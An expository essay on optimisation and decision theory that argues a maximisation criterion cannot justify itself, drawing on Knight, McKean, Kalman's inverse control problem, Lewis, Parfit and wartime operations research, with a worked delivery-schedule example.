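# Choosing what to optimise: why a maximisation criterion cannot justify itself, and what to do when metrics conflict

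## What an optimiser is given and what it works out

Optimisation is the search for the best option in a set, where "best" means the highest or lowest score on some measure. Delivery companies use it to plan routes, investors use it to divide money among assets, and engineers use it to train machine-learning models. For example, fitting a straight line to data by least squares means finding, out of all possible slopes and intercepts, the pair that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) traces the rise of linear programming, one of the main branches of the subject, to the Second World War. Mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union were then looking for the best use of limited budgets in everything from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

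An optimiser is anything that carries out such a search, whether a procedure, a machine or a manager with a spreadsheet. It starts from a measure that the search did not produce. Economists and philosophers have long asked where such measures come from and whether anyone can justify one. The answer depends on the distinction between what goes into an optimisation and what comes out.

### The parts of the problem

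Call the set of options X. An objective function, f, is a rule that gives each option x a number, and the optimiser tries to make that number as large as possible (or as small as possible, if the number is a cost). A constraint is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, whatever its score. The optimum, written x*, is the option that meets all the constraints and scores at least as high as any other option that meets them. In symbols, x* maximises f over X: f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every acceptable x in X. Laufer and colleagues use the standard textbook form:

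maximise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the decision, and each g or h expresses one constraint.

The calculation yields only x*. Somebody has to supply everything else, including the list of options, which is easy to overlook. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), an address issued as a paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the economist Roland McKean imagined a machinery company choosing how to deliver parts to its customers. Its researchers compare rail shipment with a company fleet of trucks. If nobody thinks of air freight, they can make the comparison flawlessly and still miss the best option.

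An objective function combines factual estimates, such as how much profit an option would bring, with the decision to score options by profit at all. A better forecast can correct the estimate, but it cannot show whether profit is the right thing to score. Laufer and colleagues hold that anyone who specifies an objective function is already making value judgements, meaning claims about what is good, better or more important, which facts about what will happen do not settle alone.

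Somebody "supplies" the objective in the sense that the calculation starts from it. The same person may pick the measure and run the search. McKean thought that the researcher usually had to do both, because clients could describe their general aims but would not provide a suitable measure. People can also work out one objective from another. A delivery department might derive its target, such as delivering within 48 hours at the lowest cost, from the company's wish for profit. The department's calculation then starts from that target, but the wish for profit is still an input to the reasoning as a whole.

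### Four delivery schedules

Suppose a delivery firm must choose one of four schedules. For each schedule, it has forecasts of two metrics, or quantities that someone measures: weekly profit, in thousands of dollars, and customer satisfaction, as an average survey score out of 100.

| Schedule | Weekly profit | Customer satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 |
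| D | 55 | 50 |

An optimiser maximises profit by going down the profit column and keeping the largest number seen so far, which takes three comparisons and ends at A. The same procedure on the satisfaction column also takes three comparisons but ends at C. Changing only the column therefore changes the result from the schedule with the least satisfied customers to the schedule with the lowest profit.

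A criterion is a standard for ranking options, and an objective function is a criterion in numerical form. A metric becomes a criterion when someone ranks the options by it. Changing the units doesn't change the ranking, so profit in cents puts the four schedules in the same order as profit in dollars.

Constraints can also change which schedule is best. If the firm requires a satisfaction score of at least 50, A is ruled out and B becomes the most profitable schedule left. A floor of 70 leaves only C. A floor of 40 changes nothing, since A already meets it, and Laufer and colleagues call such a constraint trivial. They also point out that a constraint protects something valuable only up to the floor. Above it, the constraint gives no reason to prefer a higher score, so optimal solutions tend to be at the boundary. For example, a property developer who is maximising profit and has to include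 a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will include only the minimum.

Whether a concern is treated as an objective or a constraint can therefore matter a good deal. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit under contracts that require some service to low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both options take account of access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of access.

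"Optimal" is therefore a weak recommendation until one knows which problem was solved. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise", as Laufer and colleagues suggest, produces an equally optimal answer from the opposite end of the scale. In the delivery example, schedule A both minimises satisfaction and maximises profit. Schedule D is worse than B on both metrics, but a manager who favours D can find a reason to exclude A and B, maximise profit over the remaining schedules, and report D as the optimum. Laufer and colleagues claim more generally that any decision solves some optimisation problem, given the right objective and a narrow enough set of options.

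### Efficiency and the steam engine

McKean's address contains a short argument, taken from the economist Frank Knight, that asking for the most efficient schedule does not avoid the choice of a column. On this argument, an engineer cannot measure efficiency without taking sides about what matters, even though it sounds like a physical property.

The efficiency of a steam engine is its useful output divided by its input. If all output counted, every engine would be 100 per cent efficient, because energy is conserved and every unit that enters as fuel leaves in some form, whether as motion, as warm air or in the exhaust. To tell engines apart, we have to count some outputs and leave out others. We count the motion and leave out the warm air because somebody wants the motion.

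Knight had published the argument thirty years earlier in his 1923 article "The Ethics of Competition", cited here in its Spanish translation, *La ética de la competencia* (Knight, 2002). He treats efficiency as a matter of value even in physics and engineering. He grants that in simple cases nobody will dispute which output is useful, as with an electric motor, which produces mechanical energy and heat. But when more than one output is useful, one needs a measure of their value before one can talk about efficiency.

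An engine's efficiency can depend heavily on that measure, so people can agree on every physical fact about the engine and still disagree about how efficient it is. Suppose it turns 100 units of fuel energy into 15 units of motion, 50 units of heat that warm the factory, and 35 units that go up the chimney. Someone who counts only the motion will call it 15 per cent efficient. Someone who counts the factory's heat equally will say 65 per cent, and someone who thinks a unit of that heat is worth half a unit of motion will say 40 per cent.

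Knight was criticising a proposal, which he attributed to the economist Thorstein Veblen, to take control of industry away from financiers and give it to technicians. Knight thought it grotesque to let the technicians in each field decide how much of society's productive power that field should get. Military experts would use all of it for the army and navy, and doctors could use all of it for health. In *Quotation of the Day*, a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2021) quotes Knight's conclusion that "mechanical or technical efficiency is a meaningless combination of words". In the Econlib entry on efficiency, Paul Heyne repeats the argument and also asks whose valuations count and with what weight. He explains that economists usually measure value in money, so the valuations that count are those of people who are willing and able to pay.

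"Meaningless" is probably too strong. The figure of 100 per cent holds only for a count of total energy, and Alexander (2009), in *The Concept of Efficiency*, ties the engineer's concept more closely to the second law of thermodynamics. By that law, some energy always becomes irrecoverable when an engine converts heat into work. The difference between energy that can still do work and energy that cannot is therefore physical and doesn't depend on what anyone wants. An engineer can compare a real engine with the theoretical best and get a definite answer. But the second law gives no reason to want work, and a person who bought the same machine to heat a room would count the "lost" heat as the product.

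The delivery firm uses fuel and drivers' hours, and its outputs include delivered parcels, revenue, complaints and tired drivers. Nobody can identify the efficient schedule before deciding which of these count. The answer may also depend on the purpose. McKean remarks that a steam engine can be poor at converting fuel into usable energy and still be good at making profits for its owner.

### A failing proxy and a wrong objective

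People seldom score options by what they really want. McKean's machinery company would like to maximise profit, but its researchers cannot say with any confidence how each delivery system would affect future profits, so they use something they can work with, such as the cost of 48-hour service. That cost is a proxy, a metric that people use in place of what they really want. The goal of maximising profit is itself ambiguous. One policy may bring more profit this year and less in five years' time, and another may bring more every year but with a greater risk of huge losses. The managers cannot choose between such policies by maximising profit until they decide how much they mind waiting and how much they mind risk.

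A proxy fails when it stops tracking what people want. McKean illustrates this with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judged his progress by how fast he was closing on the car ahead. One driver, who had tuned his car to do 120 miles an hour, let the policeman come near and then accelerated away. The gap opened so suddenly that the policeman thought his motorcycle had stopped, and he got off to see what was wrong.

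Laufer and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that helps distribute health services to some 200 million Americans a year. The developers trained it to predict patients' future health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so cost was a biased measure of need, and the algorithm recommended extra resources for fewer of them than it should have. In principle, the remedy is to measure need better.

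Better measurement does not help when the measure is already accurate and the aim is wrong. *Efficiency and the Social Ideal*, a short address that Emmett (2011) includes in a volume on Knight's years in Iowa City, makes the general point that a person can be as efficient in working for a bad end as for a good one. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a shirt company chooses its textile supplier by lowest cost, and the cheapest factory turns out to have dangerous working conditions. The cost figures are correct, and more precise figures would lead to the same choice, because nothing in the company's objective concerns the workers. McKean's example of a football player who makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal fits less well, because the player wanted to score for his own side and was only mistaken about which goal to run to.

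One way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether perfect measurement would resolve the complaint. It would for the health algorithm but not for the shirts. The test requires knowing what people originally wanted, which the model alone does not show. If the algorithm's owners had only ever wanted to predict spending, then cost was not a proxy, and the objection is to their aim. Laufer and colleagues face a similar limit when they try to assign blame, because nobody can tell from the optimisation problem alone whether its designers overlooked a value or left it out on purpose.

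The satisfaction column in the delivery example can be read in the same two ways. If the firm cares about satisfied customers only because they order again, satisfaction is a proxy for later profit, and the choice between A and C depends on a forecast of repeat orders. If the owners want their customers to be satisfied for its own sake, satisfaction is one of their final ends, and no profit forecast can settle the choice.

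Knight's remarks on final ends are inconsistent. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he wrote that a business has a single end, to make money, which its founders settle before the business exists, and that every later decision concerns means. Elsewhere in the book he suggested that people take up their goals more or less at random and then treat them as absolute. Two years later he denied that people regard their wants as final. He rejected the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes, answering that people dispute about them more than about anything else.

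## Why a maximisation criterion cannot justify itself

A manager who chooses schedule A can defend it by saying that it earns the most. If someone asks why profit should decide the matter, she cannot answer by repeating the calculation, because the calculation started from profit. She might say instead that profit is the best criterion to use. But "best" needs a criterion too, so the question comes back. The general argument goes like this:

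1. "Optimal" always means optimal by some criterion.
2. Every option is optimal by some criterion.
3. So calling an option optimal supports it only if something supports the criterion. That support has to come from the criterion itself, from another criterion, or from nothing further.

The argument leaves open whether profit is a good criterion. It concerns only whether maximising could be what makes it one.

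### Every option is optimal by some criterion

By definition, an optimum needs a criterion, since no option can score highest without a measure to score it by. Judging Schedule B better than D also requires a standard, even though B beats D on both profit and satisfaction and nobody has to choose between the two columns. The judgement depends on assuming that more profit and more satisfaction are both improvements, and that nothing outside the table, such as the drivers' hours, counts against B.

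The manager who wants schedule D can write down a function that scores D as 1 and A, B and C as 0, and an optimiser maximising it will return D. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, give the general version, a function worth 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for every other possibility. By that function, everything anyone does is optimal. They set it aside as useless because its definition already contains the answer an optimiser would be looking for. They make the same complaint about "survival of the fittest" when "fittest" means whatever survives. Under that definition, nobody can identify the fittest before seeing what survives.

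Even if a criterion must be general and stated in advance, the manager can easily choose one that favours D. Suppose she proposes keeping weekly profit as close as possible to $55,000, so that a schedule loses one point for every thousand dollars it is away from the target. D loses nothing, B loses 5 points, C loses 25 and A loses 45. This looks like ordinary financial planning, and she may have a good reason for the target. But D's perfect score isn't such a reason, because she could have set a target that favoured any of the other three schedules.

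### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers encountered the same triviality and worked out what is needed to avoid it. A control law is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions, such as setting a ship's rudder according to how far the ship is off course. Engineers usually start with a performance index, a quantity they want to keep small, and calculate the law that minimises it. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) starts instead from a control law and looks for all the performance indices for which it is optimal. A RAND paper, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, likewise starts from an optimal policy and looks for the criterion functions that lead to it.

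In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) point out that for any control system one can define a cost that makes it optimal. This includes unstable systems, in which a small disturbance grows until it becomes disastrous. Asking whether a system is optimal for some cost is therefore uninteresting unless the choice of cost is restricted.

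Kalman's analysis covers a narrow class of cases. The system and the control law both follow linear equations with constant coefficients, the engineer can measure every variable that describes the system's state, and there is only one control. The quantity to be minimised is quadratic, roughly a sum of squared errors and squared control efforts.

A small example shows how the restriction gives the question content. Suppose a vehicle drifts away from its course at a speed equal to its distance x from the course, and the steering u adds to or subtracts from that speed:

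dx/dt = x + u

The law u = −kx steers back in proportion to the error, and it returns the vehicle to its course whenever k is greater than 1. Let the cost be the total, over all future time, of qx² + u². The number q is positive and expresses how much being off course matters compared with the effort of steering. Of all possible laws, the one with the lowest cost has

k = 1 + √(1 + q)

Every cost of this kind therefore gives a k above 2. The law with k = 3 is optimal for q = 3. The law with k = 1.5 also brings the vehicle back, but no positive q makes it optimal.

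Kalman's central theorem gives the general test, which uses a quantity called the return difference. To find it, engineers imagine cutting the feedback loop, sending a signal in at the cut and subtracting what comes back. A stable law is optimal for some cost in Kalman's class exactly when the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. For slowly changing signals, its size is 2 when k = 3, so feedback halves the effect of small variations in the components. When k = 1.5, its size is only 0.5, so feedback doubles the effect. The theorem thus ties optimality to something engineers already wanted from feedback.

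This content disappears if we allow a wider class of costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if quadratic costs can include a term that multiplies the state by the control, every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is optimal for some such cost. In the vehicle example, take the cost (u + 1.5x)², which expands to u² + 3ux + 2.25x². It is zero exactly when u = −1.5x, so the law with k = 1.5 is now optimal. If we replace 1.5 with 0.5 in both the law and the cost, the cost is still zero, but the vehicle runs further and further off course. This cost measures only departure from the law itself, much as the manager's function measures only whether the schedule is D.

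Somebody therefore has to decide which costs to admit. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to exclude any definition of optimality that control engineers would universally consider undesirable or impractical. They also regretted having to exclude interesting costs that the theory of the time could not handle. These grounds are sensible, but they come from engineers' experience and the state of their mathematics. They could not have come from the optimality of a law, since every law is optimal for some cost unless somebody restricts the costs.

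People's behaviour cannot show which criterion is the right one. Obermayer and Muckler hoped to learn what human operators optimise when they steer or track a target. They assumed that operators optimise something and calculated performance indices from existing mathematical models of operators, but their data were inconclusive. Very different criteria can also fit the same behaviour. Obermayer and Muckler cite a result by Sherman that, for certain kinds of signal, the predictor with the smallest average squared error is also best by other measures that increase with the size of the error. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) are still working out when observed optimal behaviour determines a unique cost function. Even when it does, an observer learns only what someone is pursuing. If an observer correctly inferred from a firm's schedules that it was maximising profit, that would not settle whether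 an employee was right to think it shouldn't.

### Rules that rank themselves first

We can test whether a criterion can support itself by treating the rules as options and comparing what happens to the delivery firm under each.

| Rule adopted | Schedule chosen | Weekly profit | Customer satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | A | 100 | 40 |
| Maximise satisfaction | C | 30 | 90 |

The profit rule yields more profit than the satisfaction rule (100 against 30) but less satisfaction (40 against 90). Each rule comes first by its own measure, so neither result helps the firm choose between them.

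This is bound to happen whenever a rule affects the world only through the option that people choose by it. Suppose that rule f leads to option x_f, which has the highest f-score in the set, and that a rival rule g leads to some option x_g in the same set. Then

f(x_f) ≥ f(x_g)

because nothing in the set scores higher on f than x_f does. The same reasoning works for every rule, including the one that gives D a score of 1 and everything else 0. A manager who says that the profit rule produces the most profit is therefore telling the truth, but the manager who favours D can say just as much for her own rule.

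The philosopher David Lewis (1971) studied a similar problem about prediction in *Immodest Inductive Methods*. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. People want to use the most accurate method, but they need some method to estimate how accurate the candidates are, and the answer may depend on which one they use. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader could not tell which magazine to consult without already having consulted the right one.

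Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thinks immodesty is too easy to achieve to be a good reason to trust a method. In an example he takes from S. F. Barker, a fortune-teller checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and she sees the answer "Yes".

Criteria are harder to justify than inductive methods in one respect. All inductive methods aim at accuracy, so later events can show that the fortune-teller's predictions were wrong. But the two managers at the delivery firm may agree completely about what will happen. If the firm adopts schedule A and gets the profit of 100 and satisfaction score of 40 that both forecast, they will still disagree about whether it was a good week.

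### Rules that fail their own test

A rule can fail by its own measure if adopting it has side effects. Suppose many customers leave when they learn that the firm follows the profit rule, so that rule earns only 25, while the satisfaction rule still earns 30. An owner who cares only about profit should then adopt the satisfaction rule.

Better forecasting may not fix the profit rule. If the customers object to the firm's motive, they may leave even when the managers pick schedule C, because the managers picked it to increase profit. The firm would still earn 100 if it hid its rule, but that depends on the managers being able to keep the secret.

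In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory self-defeating if following it, or trying to follow it, is not the most effective way to achieve the aims it gives people. Adams (1989) sets out Parfit's definitions in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of the book. Parfit's main example is the self-interest theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him.

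According to this theory, the supremely rational disposition is never to deny oneself anything for others' sake. But a person with that disposition may well have a worse life. Strong desires for achievement or for other people's good make many people happy, and he may lack them. He will also find it hard to hide what he is like, and losing other people's trust may harm him greatly. Parfit calls this *indirect* self-defeat, because the harm comes from the person's disposition and would occur even if every one of his actions were the best available to him. The delivery firm's rule is also indirectly self-defeating, because customers leave in response to the rule and would have stayed if the firm had adopted schedule A for some other reason.

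Parfit does not think that indirect self-defeat refutes the self-interest theory. A person who accepts the theory and sees that his selfishness is making his life worse has a self-interested reason to become less selfish, if he can. In Parfit's words, the theory therefore "does not fail in its own terms". Similarly, the owner who gives up the profit rule because it earns 5 less than the alternative is still judging by profit.

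Adams finds this too generous. The self-interest theory applies to dispositions as well as actions, and under it the never self-denying disposition is the most rational one to have. Adams considers people who cannot get rid of this disposition. They are as rational as the theory allows, and for that reason they achieve its aim less well than they otherwise might. He suspects that this would weaken the wish to be rational that first drew someone to the theory. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) also resists Parfit's view that there is nothing necessarily wrong with a moral theory that is only indirectly self-defeating.

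The disagreement depends on what the criterion is for. If profit is only a standard for ranking outcomes, Parfit's defence works, and an outcome that earns 30 is still better than one that earns 25. If managers are also supposed to care about profit and aim at it, Adams has a point, since managers with that aim will earn less. The owner in the example can still judge outcomes by profit but has to stop telling managers to aim at it.

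Rules can also fail because people are bad at following them. Parfit says that the self-interest theory is not too difficult to follow, but Adams doubts this, because most people find it hard to know what will be best for them. Some moral code might guide them to their own good more reliably than their own judgement does, but they might be unable to use this fact if they could never bring themselves to believe it when it mattered. Similarly, a delivery firm with poor profit forecasts might earn more over the years by trying to please its customers.

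A criterion may also work for each person who follows it but fail when everyone follows it. Parfit imagines poor fishermen whose stocks are running out. Whatever the others do, each can feed his own children slightly better by not limiting his catch, but if none limits his catch, all the children end up much worse off. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone's aims are certain to be achieved less well when everyone follows it successfully.

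Whether this counts as a failure depends on who is meant to use the theory. Adams compares the self-interest theorist to an investment adviser, who doesn't promise that her advice will work if everyone takes it. Parfit thinks morality is different because it is a code for everybody, and that common-sense morality therefore fails when it tells each fisherman to put his own children first. Adams answers, citing Arthur Kuflik, that common-sense morality already tells the fishermen to work together to limit the catch, and Parfit later granted this. An adviser who recommends the profit rule to one delivery firm can ignore the problem, but a trade association has to address it if it recommends the rule to all of them.

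### What a rule gains by passing

Lewis argues that trust in a rule can be stable only if the rule passes its own test. Suppose someone trusts a method that rates a rival as more accurate than itself. If she wants accuracy, she should switch to the rival. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, a later note by Lewis, gives the same reason for requiring immodesty, which means passing this test. The requirement eliminates some candidates, but we need other grounds for choosing among those that remain. At the delivery firm, it rules out the profit rule as a guide if customers react as described, and leaves the satisfaction rule and the rule that favours D.

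The test would be more useful if only one candidate passed it, and Lewis found a case in which this happens. He considered a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described, each with a number λ that measures how cautiously it learns from experience. To estimate how common something is, these methods add λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the k possible kinds, to the s real ones. If s_i of the real observations are of kind i, the estimated chance that the next one will also be of kind i is

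(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

For example, suppose that parcels are either late or on time, and that the only parcel anyone has checked was on time. With λ = 2, the chance that the next parcel will be on time is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. After ten parcels, all on time, it rises to eleven twelfths. With λ = 0, the chance is 1 after a single parcel.

Lewis measured accuracy by average squared error, as Carnap had, and assumed a population of fixed size. He proved that, for any given sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest. It seems, then, that someone who had already narrowed the choice to this family could use the methods' own estimates to choose one.

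The trouble is that when the sample is empty, or everything in it is of one kind, the only immodest method is the one with λ = 0. After one punctual parcel, this method assigns complete certainty to every parcel being punctual. If that were true, a method with no caution would make no errors, so it estimates its own error as zero.

Only this method passes its own test, but Lewis rejects it because it jumps to certainty on little or no evidence. He still requires immodesty, and suggests either considering a larger family of methods or measuring accuracy differently. He prefers to change the measure, noting that Carnap had used squared error without arguing for it in the book in question. Lewis thus rejects the measure as well as the method it favoured, because he finds the method's verdicts unreasonable.

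### Deciding how to decide

A criterion can also get its support from another criterion. The owners may want profit because it gives them an income, and they may want the income for their families' comfort. Each step can be sound, but the last criterion has no support from the steps before it. Circular support doesn't help, because if the firm seeks profit in order to grow and growth in order to make a profit, the two aims together support themselves, as each rule did alone.

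By the 1960s, a computer program could produce the optimal control law once someone specified the performance index. Obermayer and Muckler report that some designers tried one index after another until they got a system they judged to be good. They quote two engineers, Reynolds and Rynaski, who said openly that the real criterion was the judgement designers applied during this trial and error. The designers were therefore choosing the official index by a standard that nobody had written down.

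Obermayer and Muckler conclude that the choice of index is "arbitrary and subjective". "Arbitrary" seems too strong, since a designer who rejects an index because it produces an unstable aircraft has a good reason, though that reason does not come from the calculation.

A related regress arises even when everyone agrees on the objective, because calculation takes time and money. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would take about 77 years to check them all. Faster methods exist, but a manager still has to decide which one to use and how long to run it. To decide this optimally, she has to weigh the likely savings against the time and money the search would take. Working that out also takes time, so she has to decide how much effort to put into it, and so on without end.

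Economists have studied this regress as a problem for theories of rational choice. *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988) examines it, and *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) treats it as an obstacle to describing thought that takes time and effort as another layer of optimisation. *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman, 1991) is more hopeful. It gives conditions under which the levels converge, so that a theorist can describe the person as solving a single problem that takes all of them into account.

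In practice, the stakes usually shrink from one level to the next. Finding a good route might save a manager $100, setting the right search time might save $10, and improving how she sets that time might save $1. A sensible manager therefore stops early, relying on a rough sense of the stakes. She has not optimised that sense, because doing so would restart the regress.

A complete solution to this problem would not justify her objective either. She counts savings in dollars at every level, so she can learn at most how best to pursue profit when thinking costs money. Someone who ran the same analysis with satisfaction in place of dollars would get an equally complete answer.

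### If all justification ends somewhere

One can object that this argument rules out too much, since every justification stops somewhere. People who defend learning from experience by saying that it has worked so far are relying on experience. Anyone who demanded a further reason at every step would have to give up science and common sense along with profit maximisation. On this view, a maximisation criterion is no less justified than anything else.

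It seems right that a manager can reasonably care about profit without a further criterion behind it, and the argument doesn't have to deny this. But her colleague can just as reasonably care about satisfaction. If the firm then adopts schedule A, it does so because someone put profit first, and the optimiser's report that A is optimal adds no support to the manager's side of the dispute.

The comparison with learning from experience also makes the profit rule look better justified than it is. Profit has a serious rival in the next column of the table, whereas induction in general has few, because hardly anyone can get through a day without expecting the future to resemble the past in some way. Particular inductive methods do have many rivals.

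Even without a further criterion, some places to stop are better than others. Lewis gave up a measure of accuracy because of what it implied about a single observation. Parfit's best objection to the self-interest theory, by his own account, is that some other aims, such as achievement and the good of other people, seem no less rational than a bias in one's own favour. He later remarked that this "hardly deserves the name" of argument, but Adams finds it more convincing than Parfit's elaborate arguments about time. In both cases, people changed their minds about a standard by looking at what it implied or by comparing it directly with others. They weren't maximising anything, except in the trivial sense that any behaviour maximises a function that scores 1 for whatever happens.

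### An aim built into agency

A more ambitious reply is that one aim needs no outside support because nobody can act without it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2009) defends a view of this kind in *Self-Constitution*. Some standards follow from what a thing is. A house is a shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and a builder who asks why houses should keep out the rain doesn't understand what a house is. Korsgaard thinks action has such standards too. On her view, to act is to make oneself the author of what one does, and a person can do this only by following the principles of practical reason. Anyone who acts is therefore already committed to those principles.

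In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch replied by granting, for the sake of argument, that a certain aim is part of being an agent, and asking why anyone should be an agent. A person could be content to be a "shmagent", who is very much like an agent but lacks that aim. Similarly, he argues, trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of playing chess, but this gives someone a reason to try for checkmate only if they have a reason to play.

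Defenders of views like Korsgaard's answer that acting, unlike playing chess, is unavoidable. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is something an agent does. This difference is real but may not be enough, because a prisoner forced to play chess every day could still wonder whether he had any reason to win. Adams raises a similar doubt about theories of rationality when he asks why anyone should care which ultimate aim is supremely rational. He adds that the question will not seem idle to people who have tried, in an existential crisis, to reason themselves into caring about anything.

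Even if Korsgaard is right, her conclusion is unlikely to help the delivery firm choose. If everyone has an aim simply by acting, both managers already have it. The manager who picks A and the manager who picks C can each choose deliberately, take effective means to their ends and keep their preferences consistent, and the axioms of expected-utility theory require only the last of these.

An aim specific enough to favour A would have to come from something narrower than agency, such as the idea of a business. Knight remarks that a business has a single end, to make money, which suggests that a firm that puts its customers' satisfaction ahead of profit is not a business. But the owners can accept that definition and still prefer to use the same vans to run something other than a business.

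## Whether objectives can be reasoned about

Since maximisation cannot justify a criterion, the manager who wants schedule A and the manager who wants C cannot settle their dispute by running the optimiser again. One may still be able to show that the other is mistaken, or each may only be able to report a preference, as people do about flavours of ice cream.

### The instrumental view of reason

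On the instrumental view, people can reason about how to achieve their aims but not about what their ultimate aims should be. The classic source is *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He thought people use reason to discover relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and matters of fact, such as what causes what. Neither kind of discovery moves people to act unless they already want something. A forecast that schedule A will earn $100,000 gives a manager a motive only if she cares about the money. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", using "passions" to mean all wants and feelings.

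Hume allowed that people loosely call a want unreasonable when it depends on a mistake, for example when someone fears a thing that doesn't exist or chooses a means that will not work. Strictly speaking, he thought, only the belief is at fault, and a want that involves no false belief cannot be contrary to reason. So he wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

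Later in the *Treatise*, Hume complained that moral writers slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Philosophers usually read him as saying that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. For example, "A earns the most" does not entail "the firm should adopt A" unless we add the premise that the firm should adopt whatever earns the most. This claim is weaker than the one about the passions, because someone might still argue for that premise from other premises about value.

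The economist Lionel Robbins built a similar division into his definition of economics. *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) defines the subject as the study of behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses, and holds that economists, as economists, are neutral between ends. Robbins wrote that analysis can often help people who disagree about means, but that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if the difference is small. He thought economists could still tell people what they would have to give up to pursue their aims, and whether they can achieve all of them together.

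Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions in organisations, called reason "a gun for hire" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He argued that conclusions need premises and rules of inference do not supply any, so values have to enter the reasoning from outside.

This is right, but physicists need premises too, and hardly anyone infers that physics is a matter of preference. If objectives differ from physics here, it must be because observation can correct a physicist's premises and nothing similar can correct a final end. The instrumental view depends on that claim, so we need to look at how people criticise objectives.

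### Guns on merchant ships

Even Hume would accept that facts can count against an objective that people want for the sake of something else. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, describe a case from the Second World War, when scientists began to advise commanders on how to use their equipment. Enemy aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the obvious answer was to fit the ships with anti-aircraft guns. But the guns were expensive and also needed elsewhere, and people had argued about them for nearly a year.

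The guns first looked like a waste, since ships shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks. The analysts then realised that this was the wrong thing to count, because the guns were there to protect the ships. They compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or didn't use it. In low-level attacks, gunfire spoiled the bombers' aim and more than halved the chance of a ship being sunk. The naval-history blog Naval Gazing gives the figures as 25 per cent without gunfire and 10 per cent with it. Results were similar for dive-bombing attacks, and the ships kept their guns.

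The comparison is imperfect because some of the ships that did not fire may have been taken by surprise, which would have made them easier targets anyway. More importantly, these figures could settle the argument only because both sides wanted the ships to survive. Both measures were accurate, and someone who wanted the guns to wear down the enemy's air force would still have used the 4 per cent figure.

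Even with that agreement, the finding that guns saved merchant ships doesn't show that those ships were the best place for the guns. McKean says the cost of a programme is whatever one gives up to have it. Here that includes what the same guns and crews would have achieved elsewhere, which Morse and Kimball do not estimate in their account of the case.

They do compare costs and benefits for another device, a net hung from booms to stop torpedoes. The navy fitted about 590 ships with nets, and submarines later torpedoed 10 ships whose nets were in use. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, so the analysts recommended fitting no more. They considered money, time, cargo space and the labour of building and maintaining the nets, but none of these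 covers the sailors' lives. Someone who valued those lives highly enough could accept every figure and still want the nets, unless the money would have saved more lives if spent another way.

Facts can settle many questions about objectives when people share a higher goal. In late 1942, the British could use aircraft to escort convoys, bomb submarine bases or patrol the Bay of Biscay, which submarines crossed on their way to the Atlantic. The direct results were hard to compare, since bombing delayed repairs and patrols sank submarines. Morse and Kimball converted the results of all three uses into merchant ships saved.

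| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting every convoy all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing submarine bases | about 1 |

For the last row, they estimated that about 1,100 flights had deprived the Germans of 15 submarine-months at sea. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids had saved about 12 ships. An officer who favoured bombing because it damaged submarine bases would have had to reconsider if he wanted to damage bases in order to save ships.

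### The criterion problem

McKean's address elaborated on *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, an article by Charles Hitch (1953), another RAND economist. Hitch complained that researchers usually "solved" the criterion problem by taking the first plausible measure they thought of. If they thought of several, they tried them all and compromised among the results. He thought this far too casual, because calculating with the wrong criterion means answering the wrong question. The number of aircraft shot down is a good example of a wrong criterion.

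Three years later, in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a comment on an address by the mathematician Bernard Koopman, Hitch (1956) criticised the view that analysts should stay out of choosing criteria. He suspected that researchers avoided the subject because it involves value judgements and so seemed unscientific to them. Some let the customer choose. Others had their machines optimise for every measure they could think of and then took something like a majority vote, as if all criteria were equally good. He called both habits escapism. In his experience, results depended far more on the choice of criterion than on the choice of mathematical model, which researchers debated at length.

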